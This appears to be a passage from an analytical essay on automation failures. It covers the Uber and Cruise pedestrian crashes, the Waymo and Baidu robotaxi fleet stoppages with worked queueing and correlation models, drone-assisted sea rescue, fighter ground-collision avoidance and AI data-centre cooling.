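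Suppose the software estimates a probability $p$ that a hazard is real. Braking for nothing has a cost $C_F$, and failing to brake for a real hazard has a cost $C_M$. If a human backup catches a share $a$ of the hazards that the software misses, braking is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + (1-a)\,C_M}$$

Suppose a missed pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a needless emergency stop. If the safety driver catches 99% of what the software misses, the car should brake only when the hazard is at least 9% likely to be real. If the driver catches 66%, roughly the share of the time that the Tempe driver was not looking down, the threshold falls to 0.3%. Without a driver, it is 0.1%. A company that assumes its drivers catch 99% when they catch 66% will set the threshold about 30 times too high.

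Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms, but a car at 72 km/h travels 20 metres during each second of waiting. A car at 40 km/h can wait until an obstacle is closer and easier to identify, because it needs only about 9 metres to brake to a stop, compared with 29 metres at 72 km/h. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but it had also cut its top testing speed from 72 to 40 km/h, so its report does not show that the software could have done without the delay at the higher speed.

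### San Francisco, October 2023

A human driver started the second accident. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined their timelines and drew safety lessons that both firms had left out.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman started crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed in front of the taxi, which kept accelerating because its software predicted she would be out of its way in time. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her path. The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h without braking, and its driver later fled.

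The taxi's software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only for conflicts with its own path. The Nissan hit her, and the impact carried her onto the Nissan and then threw her into the taxi's lane. From the first impact on, the software tracked her only intermittently. It detected something in the road and began to brake a quarter of a second before the taxi hit her at 30 km/h. A front wheel ran over her, and the taxi stopped with her underneath.

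The taxi stayed still for about a twentieth of a second. Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop after some collisions and to pull over after others that seemed less serious. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used to locate objects in collision detection picked up little of the woman except a raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact and began to pull the taxi over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error, the software did not treat this as a place to stop. The taxi moved forward about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h, dragging the woman along the road. It stopped because her body was making a wheel slip, which the software registered as a loss of normal control. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

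Pulling over is meant to protect passengers and other traffic from a car stopped in a live lane. The maneuver is safe only if the software correctly identifies what the car has hit and where that person or object is now. The woman was under the car, mostly out of the sensors' view, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the accident. Apart from the map error, the parts worked much as their designers intended, but they relied on a wrong model of where she was. This is the kind of failure that Leveson describes.

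Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on before finding out what had happened. It also concludes that a reasonable driver would probably still have hit the woman. The taxi reached her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, and Exponent assumes that a driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second more to stop.

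That comparison is too pessimistic about human drivers, because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. The taxi travelled about 23 metres in those 2.9 seconds. A driver at the same initial speed who reacted to the Nissan's collision within 2 seconds and braked at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped after about 20 metres. One who took 2.5 seconds to react would have hit her at roughly 12 km/h, and one who took 3 seconds would have hit her before braking. Some drivers would not have seen the first collision because of glare or a roof pillar. A human driver might have hit her, but would almost certainly not have dragged her.

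Koopman adds that the taxi could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane. He regards its behaviour as evidence that good sensors and fast reactions are not enough to make a car safer than a human driver. A driverless car will eventually meet events that its designers consider absurd, such as this sequence, which Cruise staff called an "insane hypothetical".

### Acting too late and moving too soon

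The car in Tempe delayed braking by a second, and the Cruise taxi in San Francisco drove off when it should have stayed where it was. The remedies for these failures are compatible, because a moving car loses room to act with every second, while a stationary one can usually wait safely. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then.

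Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, even if the car blocks traffic. He suspects that Cruise designed its cars to move out of the way quickly because the public was angry about earlier taxis that had stopped in the street. Waiting is also risky when many cars stop at once. It helps only if the remote staff answer correctly, and the remote agent in the Austin school-bus case did not.

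### The end of Cruise's taxi service

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the taxi had dragged the woman, but staff who met regulators that day did not mention it. Quinn Emanuel found that they had intended to play the full video rather than describe the dragging, and that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October 2023 it suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars in the state. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

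In Leveson's terms, the regulator is also a controller, and it needs accurate information from the company to do its job. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead anyone. However, Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both the legal and the technical findings show Cruise in the best possible light. The findings are still damaging enough to Cruise to be credible on the main points.

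The chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Koopman argues that the failure to disclose the dragging did more than the crash to end Cruise's operations.

### Accidents that nobody investigates

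Crash reports leave out the accidents that the same protective functions prevented. In testimony to the US Senate about the Tempe crash, the NTSB said automated vehicles and collision avoidance technology could significantly reduce crashes and deaths. Nobody has published how many needless emergency stops Uber's delay prevented, or how often a Cruise taxi avoided a second collision by pulling over after a crash.

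Companies could collect much of this information by recording every use of such a function and having people review the videos. Suppose cars pull over after 1,000 minor collisions, this prevents 10 further crashes, and in one case the car drags a trapped person. Without the first two numbers, a regulator would know only about the dragging and might ban pulling over. Requiring cars to wait ten seconds first would probably keep most of the benefit, because few of the 10 crashes would happen in that time. It would also give remote staff a chance to notice the person under the car.

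## Fleet stoppages: San Francisco in December 2025 and Wuhan in March 2026

When the Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, remote staff connected to it within five seconds. Two years later, during a power cut in the same city, many of Waymo's taxis sent requests for help at once, and some waited long enough to block junctions, buses and an ambulance. In another correlated failure, in March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan in a single evening.

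### An afternoon and evening in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company introduced these checks as a precaution soon after starting driverless service, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

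The best account of the day comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxi service. Waymo (2026) described what its fleet did. SFMTA replied on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprinted San Francisco Chronicle story, adds the mayor's text messages to Waymo's co-chief executive.

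| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 PM | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3:00 PM | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 4:00 PM | Waymo tells the Chronicle that its cars are still serving the city |
| About 5:00 PM | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
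| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 PM | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and one is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:46 PM | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a blocked fire engine |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 PM | The city receives the most reports of trouble with driverless cars |
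| 8:24 PM | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

Waymo and the city disagree about when the problems began. Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals at first. The city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, testified that problems with the fleet began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Both accounts could be true if a few cars got in the way from the start and the general backlog formed only at about five.

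Reports peaked after Waymo had suspended the service, probably because the suspension stopped new trips but left cars on the streets. Those cars still had to reach a kerb or a depot through the same dark junctions and heavy traffic. Waymo resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

### Counting the stops

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blacked-out area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. A Waymo spokesman counted 62 retrievals by the company's crews or tow trucks and two by first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The county transportation authority, SFCTA, puts the total at 63 or more.

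SFCTA also wrote on its blackout page that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", and KQED made the same mistake. Only 829 cars were in the area, so the figure must be the number of stops, which averaged just under two per car.

The number of stops is a rough measure of disruption. It includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, and Waymo points out that only an expert review of each case could establish whether the car needed help. It leaves out stops shorter than two minutes, even if the car blocks a junction, and it counts a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one. Because each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, the cars must have stood still for more than 53 hours in total. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

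Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if each of the long stops had been at a different dark signal, more than three quarters of the crossings would have involved no such stop, so the driving software could evidently handle a dark junction. The failure came mostly from the rule that made some cars wait for an answer and the shortage of people to give one.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts initially suspected the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to remote staff. Waymo later said that the requests did arrive, but there were so many that staff fell behind.

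### Ambulances, buses and a telephone queue

The city's emergency services had little time for stopped taxis. Emergency operators took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58% more. Most of these calls were unrelated to driverless cars, but between roughly 3 and 8 PM, dispatchers also made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. They spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one person stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

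SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a quarter of the reports mentioned several cars. In seven incidents, a stopped Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes. The city believes it missed many more because its staff put their normal duties before paperwork.

The city acknowledges that the harm done by the cars is hard to separate from the harm done by the blackout. Human drivers were also stuck in traffic, and Axios reported that the regional railway and the city's light rail had to cut their services. The ambulance's delay is the one most clearly caused by the cars, because the city traced it to one stopped Waymo. The city's filing does not record what happened to the patient.

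The hotline had already failed once, on 8 June 2025. While the city's emergency centre was active, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting effective help. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### How a help desk falls behind

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a small team can cope well and then suddenly fail. Suppose 800 cars are driving through a blackout, and each meets a dark signal after every 4 minutes of driving. A remote staff of 40 people, who each need 30 seconds to handle a request, can answer 80 requests a minute. If the cars ask for help at 5% of dark signals, they send about 10 requests a minute. The staff cope easily, and about 5 cars are standing still at any moment.

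If the cars request help at every dark signal, they initially send 200 requests a minute, and a queue forms. Waiting cars meet no new signals, so the queue levels off when requests fall to 80 a minute, the most the staff can answer. Each moving car sends a request every 4 minutes, so 320 cars are then moving (80 × 4) and the other 480 are standing still. Since the staff answer 80 cars a minute, each car waits 6 minutes, including the 30 seconds that the answer takes.

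More generally, let $N$ be the number of cars, $c$ the number of requests that staff can answer per minute, $T$ the minutes of driving between signals and $q$ the share of signals at which cars ask. Once the staff are fully busy, the number of cars standing still is

$$S = N - \frac{cT}{q}$$

| Share of signals at which cars ask | Cars standing still | Wait per request |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0.5 minutes |
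| 40% | 38 | 0.5 minutes |
| 50% | 160 | 2 minutes |
| 100% | 480 | 6 minutes |

An increase from 5% to 40% hardly affects the wait, but a further increase to 50% makes it four times as long. In practice, requests arrive irregularly, so some delays would appear a little earlier, but a manager who watched only waiting times would still get little warning before the team reached what Woods calls saturation. Ten minutes after the cars start sending requests at every signal, more than 400 are stopped in the queue.

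Hiring is an expensive way to prevent this. The company would need 89 staff instead of 40 to answer every request without a queue, and most of them would have little to do on a normal day. If cars requested help at fewer than 40% of signals, the original 40 would be enough. Staffing in the model is fairly generous, at one person for every 20 cars. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43, though most of those cars were not in a blackout.

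In the model's worst case, staff would release about 4,400 cars from long stops in the 55 minutes between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. Waymo recorded 1,593 long stops over the whole 11 hours. Its overload may have been milder than the worst case, or its staff may have worked more slowly than the model assumes, which would mean fewer but longer stops. The lengths of the stops would distinguish these explanations, but Waymo has not disclosed them.

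The model also leaves out the effect of stopped cars blocking each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and speculated that a poor system for sorting requests could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. For example, staff who answer requests in order of arrival may tell a car to go while the car in front is still waiting for an answer.

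### Waymo's repairs

Waymo's main fix reduces the number of requests for remote assistance. The company can now mark a region as blacked out and alert its cars. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told city supervisors that cars at dark traffic lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the model, this would move the fleet from the bottom row of the table towards the top.

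By the end of January, Waymo had also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It has since given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to prioritise urgent problems. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, admitted that the company "did not perform well" on the day, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. He did not say how many people Waymo had added for surges, and he would not commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" messages directly into the cars' software.

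The confirmation check was meant to prevent crashes, so removing it could add some risk. Glare might make a car mistake a working signal for a dead one and go while cross traffic has a green light. The added risk depends on how often remote staff told cars not to go, and Waymo did not give that figure in its answer to the commission. If staff approved 999 of every 1,000 requests, the check prevented few mistakes and caused long queues in a blackout.

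### A hundred cars in Wuhan

Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless taxi service, had run without human drivers in Wuhan since 2022. At 8:57 PM on 31 March 2026, police there began receiving reports that its cars were blocking roads (Caixin Global, 2026). The police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure and reported no injuries. A traffic police officer said in a video that at least 100 cars had stopped (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026), and the police's preliminary investigation found that more than 100 had (AP, *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*). Baidu does not publish its fleet size, so outsiders cannot work out what share of its cars stopped.

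The doors still opened, but some passengers stayed inside because they were surrounded by heavy traffic, in some cases for nearly two hours, according to local media. Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026) reports that one passenger needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, which told him to remain in the car. After an hour in the car, he called the police, who found a driver to move it out of the traffic so he could get out. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that online videos showed other cars hitting some of the stationary taxis from behind.

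The cause is much less certain than in San Francisco. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), reported that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety strategy that made them stop where they were. The article names no source, but its account fits what customer service told one passenger that evening, that the network had failed. City officials promised on 2 April to publish the results of an inquiry. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or the details of its repairs.

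If the lost link was the cause, each car probably did what its designers intended. Stopping is a defensible response for a single car with a broken modem, as long as it can stop somewhere reasonable, but a bad one for a hundred cars on a city's ring roads. More remote staff could not have restarted cars that had lost contact with them, so the queue for remote staff that explains the San Francisco stoppage cannot explain why the Wuhan cars stopped. A staff shortage did make things worse for the Wuhan passengers, who could not get through by telephone.

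Wuhan also took far longer to recover. Baidu suspended its service across the city on 1 April, and passengers could not order cars again until August, and then only in a few outer districts. In November, local authorities told residents that Baidu was running road tests in one of these districts to prepare for a phased return of commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

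The effects spread to cities where no car had stopped. 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, found in June that Apollo Go was running again in Shenzhen and Chongqing but still offered no service in Nanjing or Hefei. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that the authorities had suspended new robotaxi licences and barred companies from adding cars to their fleets, which also affected Baidu's rivals. China started granting authorisations again in July, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

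### Why the average hides a bad day

The mathematics of correlated failure is short. Let each of $N$ cars have a probability $p$ of getting stuck on a given day, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two cars, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The average number of stuck cars is $Np$, whatever the correlation. Each car contributes $p(1-p)$ to the variance of the total, and each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs of cars adds another $r\,p(1-p)$. The variance is therefore

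$$Np(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)r]$$

In another invented example, a fleet has 800 cars, each with a 1% chance of getting stuck on a given day, so an average of 8 get stuck per day. If they fail independently, the standard deviation is 2.8, and a company with enough tow trucks for 20 cars would run short about one day in 10,000. If the correlation between any two cars is only 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 25.

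A fleet would have roughly that correlation if half its cars got stuck on one day in 250 and only 0.8% got stuck on each of the other days. The average would still be 8 stuck cars a day. On an ordinary day, between 6 and 7 cars would be stuck, slightly fewer than the independent fleet's 8. Twenty tow trucks would be enough for months at a time, until 400 cars needed towing on the same evening.

Independent failures are easier to manage in a larger fleet because their number varies less relative to the average. With 8,000 independent cars, the average number of failures is 80 and the standard deviation is about 9. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 250, which is three times the average, as it was for 800 cars. So a company cannot rely on a larger fleet to smooth out failures that share a cause.

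A snowstorm also keeps many human taxi drivers off the road at once, and a strike can stop all of them. But they do not share software, a data link or a single team of advisers, and each driver decides when to go if a traffic light is out.

### An error of management or a cost of the design

Philip Koopman told Fortune that the San Francisco stoppage was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and that it did not look like a software failure in the cars. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. The timeline supports him, since the company knew by about 3 PM that some of its own facilities had no power, and had known since June that its hotline could fail in an emergency. Suspending service at 3 PM would have given the cars two hours to get off the streets before requests surged. The ambulance and the fire crew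 encountered stopped Waymos after that surge.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo but thought the jams were avoidable. He believed the cars could have kept traffic moving if Waymo had let them cross without the extra check. If he is right, the cars had too little autonomy, and the jams came from a cautious rule that Waymo later changed with an update.

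Other experts see a problem broader than one rule. Matthew Wansley, a law professor quoted by Axios, suspects that remote help "may be more critical to safe operation than we know". Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, said a blackout was not an exotic event, since "California loses power all the time". Smith criticises treating each car as independent when the cars are part of a larger system. He also argues that a car that pauses in a live lane until someone answers, which a human driver would not do, may belong at Level 3 rather than Level 4.

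The weakness is arguably structural, because the shared software and central help that make a fleet efficient also expose its cars to the same failures. All the cars follow the same rules, so a situation that one can't handle will probably stop the others at the same time. They then request help from the same staff over the same networks. Waymo's repair reduces this dependence in one respect, because its cars can now cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without requesting help. But the company still has to recognise the blackout and notify the cars. An earthquake that cut both the power and the mobile network could leave the cars stuck waiting for help again, unless they could detect on their own that the whole district had lost power. Draft Chinese rules already address lost connections.

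Events since the repairs give some support to both views. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, even without a traffic light failure. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area, and Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars caused jams before Waymo paused its service.

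Waymo managed the flood better than the blackout. It tracked the storm in advance, reduced its fleet, and paused service at about 11 AM, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). This early suspension, which Koopman had asked for, probably kept many cars from getting stuck, but it also left passengers without the service for at least four hours in bad weather. Suspending service to protect the streets is reasonable with a few thousand taxis, but it would do much more harm if a city came to depend on them.

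The triggers so far have been a power cut, apparently a lost data link, a holiday crowd and a flood. This variety fits what Punzo and colleagues predicted, that failures with new causes keep appearing as a system changes. These cases are weak evidence of how often fleets stop, because journalists report the evenings when cars block a street and not those when they cope. San Francisco's stoppage was mainly a management error, since an earlier suspension or a different rule would have prevented most of it. The cars tend to stop together because of how the fleet is designed, and better management can limit the damage only when someone recognises the shared cause in time.

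Data on each stop would help measure that tendency. SFMTA has asked the commission to make public the number, duration and location of stops so that the city can plan for a larger fleet or a worse disaster. Waymo voluntarily released its totals for 20 December but treats its regular stoppage reports as confidential. Koopman has proposed that the company hold mock disasters at its test sites and invite city officials. Engineers there could cut the connection to fifty cars at once and count how many clear the road by themselves.

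## Case studies outside road traffic: sea rescue, aircraft and infrastructure

When Waymo's taxis stopped in San Francisco, they had no drivers on board to take over. Sea rescue, military flying and cloud computing divide the work between people and software differently. Comparing them with the taxis can help show whether the drawbacks come from AI and automation in general or from how driverless taxis use them.

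### Swedish sea rescue

Yu, Lakemond and Holmberg studied the question most directly, in a 2024 article on Swedish sea rescue in the Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management. When a boat sinks off the Swedish coast, coordinators put together a rescue from whatever help is available, including professional crews, helicopters, volunteers, and passing ferries or fishermen. The helpers may never have worked together, but losing one rescue boat rarely ends the operation, and the same people can take on a job that nobody planned for, such as towing a burning yacht out of a marina. This graceful extensibility comes from recombining people and boats that are mostly there for other reasons.

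Engineers call such an arrangement a system of systems. Its parts have separate owners and can each work alone, but together they do something none could do separately. A car is different, because its brakes and steering serve no purpose outside the car.

Yu and colleagues studied how this might change, using a Swedish research arena where engineers and rescue organisations test drones and autonomous boats. Their evidence came from the arena's yearly demonstrations from 2019 to 2023 and from eleven interviews. They found that AI both helps and constrains, at the level of a single machine performing a task and at the level of the whole rescue mission.

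A drone can fly a search pattern for hours without losing precision, stopping only to change batteries. It can search in the dark with a thermal camera, and it puts no crew at risk. But strong winds can ground it, and it can detect only what its software recognises. A drone programmed to detect only people would miss an oil slick or a drifting oar, while a fisherman who joins the search may notice either one and work out where the boat went down.

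Mission-planning software can divide a search area at sea among a dozen machines in seconds, and divide it again when one drops out. A human coordinator with a radio and a chart would take much longer. However, the software can only assign tasks to units that it can communicate with and whose abilities it has on record. It leaves out a borrowed fishing boat without a data link unless someone enters the boat by hand. The coordinator may also struggle to tell why the software has sent most of the drones north, and therefore when to overrule it.

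The study covers a single case, and much of it concerns future scenarios. Yu and colleagues did not measure resilience, for example by comparing how long rescuers took to find people with and without the drones. One of the three researchers helped set up the arena, which gave the team unusually good access but also an interest in the arena's success. A planned demonstration is also a poor test of how well a system handles surprises. The study is better evidence of how AI could help or constrain a rescue than of the size of those effects.

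### Four drones or three borrowed boats

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a gain at one level can leave a weakness at the other. A standard formula from search theory gives the chance that $n$ searchers moving at random find a person within time $t$:

$$P = 1 - e^{-nwvt/A}$$

Here $w$ is the width of the strip that each searcher can see, $v$ is the searcher's speed and $A$ is the area of sea. Suppose the area is 10.8 square kilometres and each drone sees a strip 100 metres wide while flying at 54 km/h. Four drones can then scan twice that area in an hour, and the formula gives an 86% chance of success. Three borrowed boats, whose crews also see a 100-metre strip but travel at 18 km/h, would have only a 39% chance.

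Now suppose that the drones' software never recognises one person in five, perhaps because only the head is above the water.

| Searchers | Chance of finding the person within an hour |
|---|---|
| Three borrowed boats | 39% |
| Four drones | 69% |
| Eight drones | 79% |
| Four drones and three borrowed boats | 81% |

Adding drones cannot raise the chance of finding a person above 80%, because all the drones miss the same people. The boats are much slower but could find anyone, so adding three boats helps slightly more than doubling the number of drones. The result would change if the software missed only one person in fifty, or if the boats' crews also tended to miss people with only their heads above water.

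### Openness to new uses and control over safety

Borrowed boats are useful, but letting anyone's boat or drone join the automated system is difficult, as Lakemond and Holmberg (2022) explain in *The quest for combined generativity and criticality in digital-physical complex systems*. Generativity means that a system is open to new uses, often from uncoordinated contributors, as when strangers write applications for a phone. Criticality means that a failure could kill people or do other serious damage, so the organisation responsible must control the design and be able to prove it is safe. The two conflict because every new contributor can create combinations that the organisation has not checked.

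Fighter aircraft from the Swedish company Saab illustrate the conflict. The Viggen of the late 1960s had a central computer that helped with navigation and landing, but its designers made sure the pilot could fly safely without it, so they could add functions without endangering the aircraft. In its successor, the Gripen, computers took over flight control. By the early 1990s the aircraft had become too complicated for any one person to understand, and Saab had to adopt much more formal methods.

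Those methods are slow. DO-178B, a widely used standard for aviation software, classifies programs by the harm their failure could cause. Software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet 66 objectives, and someone other than the developer must check 25 of them. Software whose failure would have only minor effects must meet 28, with 2 checked independently. Programmers can therefore try new ideas far more easily in the second category.

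In the newest Gripen, critical and less critical programs run on the same computers but in separate partitions. Engineers who change one program can focus their tests on its partition and the connections to the rest of the system. This leaves the flight controls untouched and makes new functions cheaper to add.

Partitions help less in a system of systems that uses AI. A partition can stop a drone's image recognition from overwriting its flight control program, but a drone that reports its position correctly can still wrongly report that the sea is empty. *Fluid Boundaries in Emerging Complex Intelligent Systems* (2024) argues that AI makes a system more generative and its boundaries more fluid. It describes limiting this openness through safety requirements for each contributing system and human oversight of the whole. Such requirements would exclude some borrowed boats, probably including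 that of the fisherman with a radio. A rescue service could still use uncertified boats if people directed them in the old way, alongside the software, but it would then have to keep coordinators who know how to do this.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a task, or unconscious from a hard turn. Such crashes account for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, Lockheed Martin's description of its system that prevents them. The software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It then returns control to the pilot, according to Aviation Today (2018). The system follows fixed rules rather than learned ones, so it is autonomous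 without being opaque like a trained network.

The Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the system saved two pilots within four months, while two others died in the last two months of that year in separate F-16 crashes of the kind it is designed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, credits it in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably as of a different date. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that the system also saved three F-22s, including one over Alaska in June 2020 whose pilot had become disoriented.

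Developers and the Air Force supply these counts, but some of the saves are hard to dispute. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart. Without the software, an unconscious pilot in a diving jet has very little chance of recovering in time, whereas a distracted one might look up and recover unaided. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction by developers of open-source versions, states that no F-16 has had such an accident in more than eight years since the system was installed. It offers no data for this, and AFRL itself estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the deaths.

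### Why the fighter system takes so little from the pilot

*Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) lists the designers' three priorities for the system in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and avoid ground collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because a pilot who finds the system a nuisance may switch it off and lose its protection entirely. The first priority means that the software should act only when it is very likely to improve matters. For example, if it cannot verify the readings from its orientation sensors, it disables itself, because otherwise it might fly the aircraft into the ground.

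Between January and October 1997, test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California flew an F-16 towards the ground to find out how late an automatic recovery must start to avoid being a nuisance. They triggered the recovery themselves, at lower and lower altitudes as long as they felt comfortable, and rated their anxiety after each run. A recovery was a nuisance if it started more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the planned manoeuvre could still clear the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by that 1.5-second mark, so the software prevents almost nothing a pilot would want to do, except a few manoeuvres uncomfortably close to the ground.

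This works because a fighter can recover very late. If an aircraft dives at an angle $\gamma$ and speed $v$ and pulls up with a load of $n$ g at constant speed, the height it loses before it levels out is

$$h = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}$$

An aircraft that pulls up at 5 g from a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second loses about 134 metres of altitude and levels off in 2.6 seconds. A transport aircraft limited to 2 g would lose 513 metres at the same speed. At 120 metres per second it would lose only 185 metres, but would still need about six seconds. Software must therefore start the transport aircraft's pull-up earlier, when the pilots may still be planning to turn away from the mountain, so it will sometimes interrupt a safe plan.

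Suplisson therefore looked for ways to let heavy aircraft turn around terrain as well as climb over it. In simulations, a method that calculated the best escape path for each situation could act later, or with gentler control movements, than one that chose among five planned manoeuvres. The more flexible method needed more computation, and Suplisson did not try to show that it could run in real time on an aircraft. Demand for such a system was also lower. Heavy aircraft carry at least two pilots, and Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today that they had no plans for one in the near future.

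Car makers face a harder version of the same problem. Uber's software in Tempe delayed hard braking by one second, also to avoid needless interventions, but it could not reliably recognise a pedestrian or predict her path. Terrain, by contrast, does not move and is mapped before the flight. An F-16 pilot also flies by hand or actively directs the aircraft for much of the flight, whereas the safety driver in Tempe had nothing to do but watch.

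The system could still reduce safety margins indirectly. Pilots who trust it might fly lower or let themselves be distracted more often, as Woods's law of stretched systems would predict. Counts of saves cannot rule this out, because they would also include pilots who were saved after overconfidence got them into trouble.

### Running a data centre and a cloud service

Software that runs infrastructure works continuously, so it cannot wait until the last second to act. Google uses AI to control the cooling of its data centres, the buildings that house its servers. Its AI laboratory, DeepMind, explained the method in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Every five minutes, the software takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use and chooses those that should save the most energy without breaking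 safety limits. The data centre's own control system checks these settings before applying them.

The energy savings were about 12% at first and rose to around 30% after some months, as the software gathered data. DeepMind deliberately kept the software within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings, which engineers can measure in kilowatt-hours, for reliability. The software discards actions when it has low confidence in them, and operators can return to the older rule-based controls at any time. The figures are the company's own, and they measure efficiency in normal operation rather than how the cooling would cope with an unfamiliar emergency.

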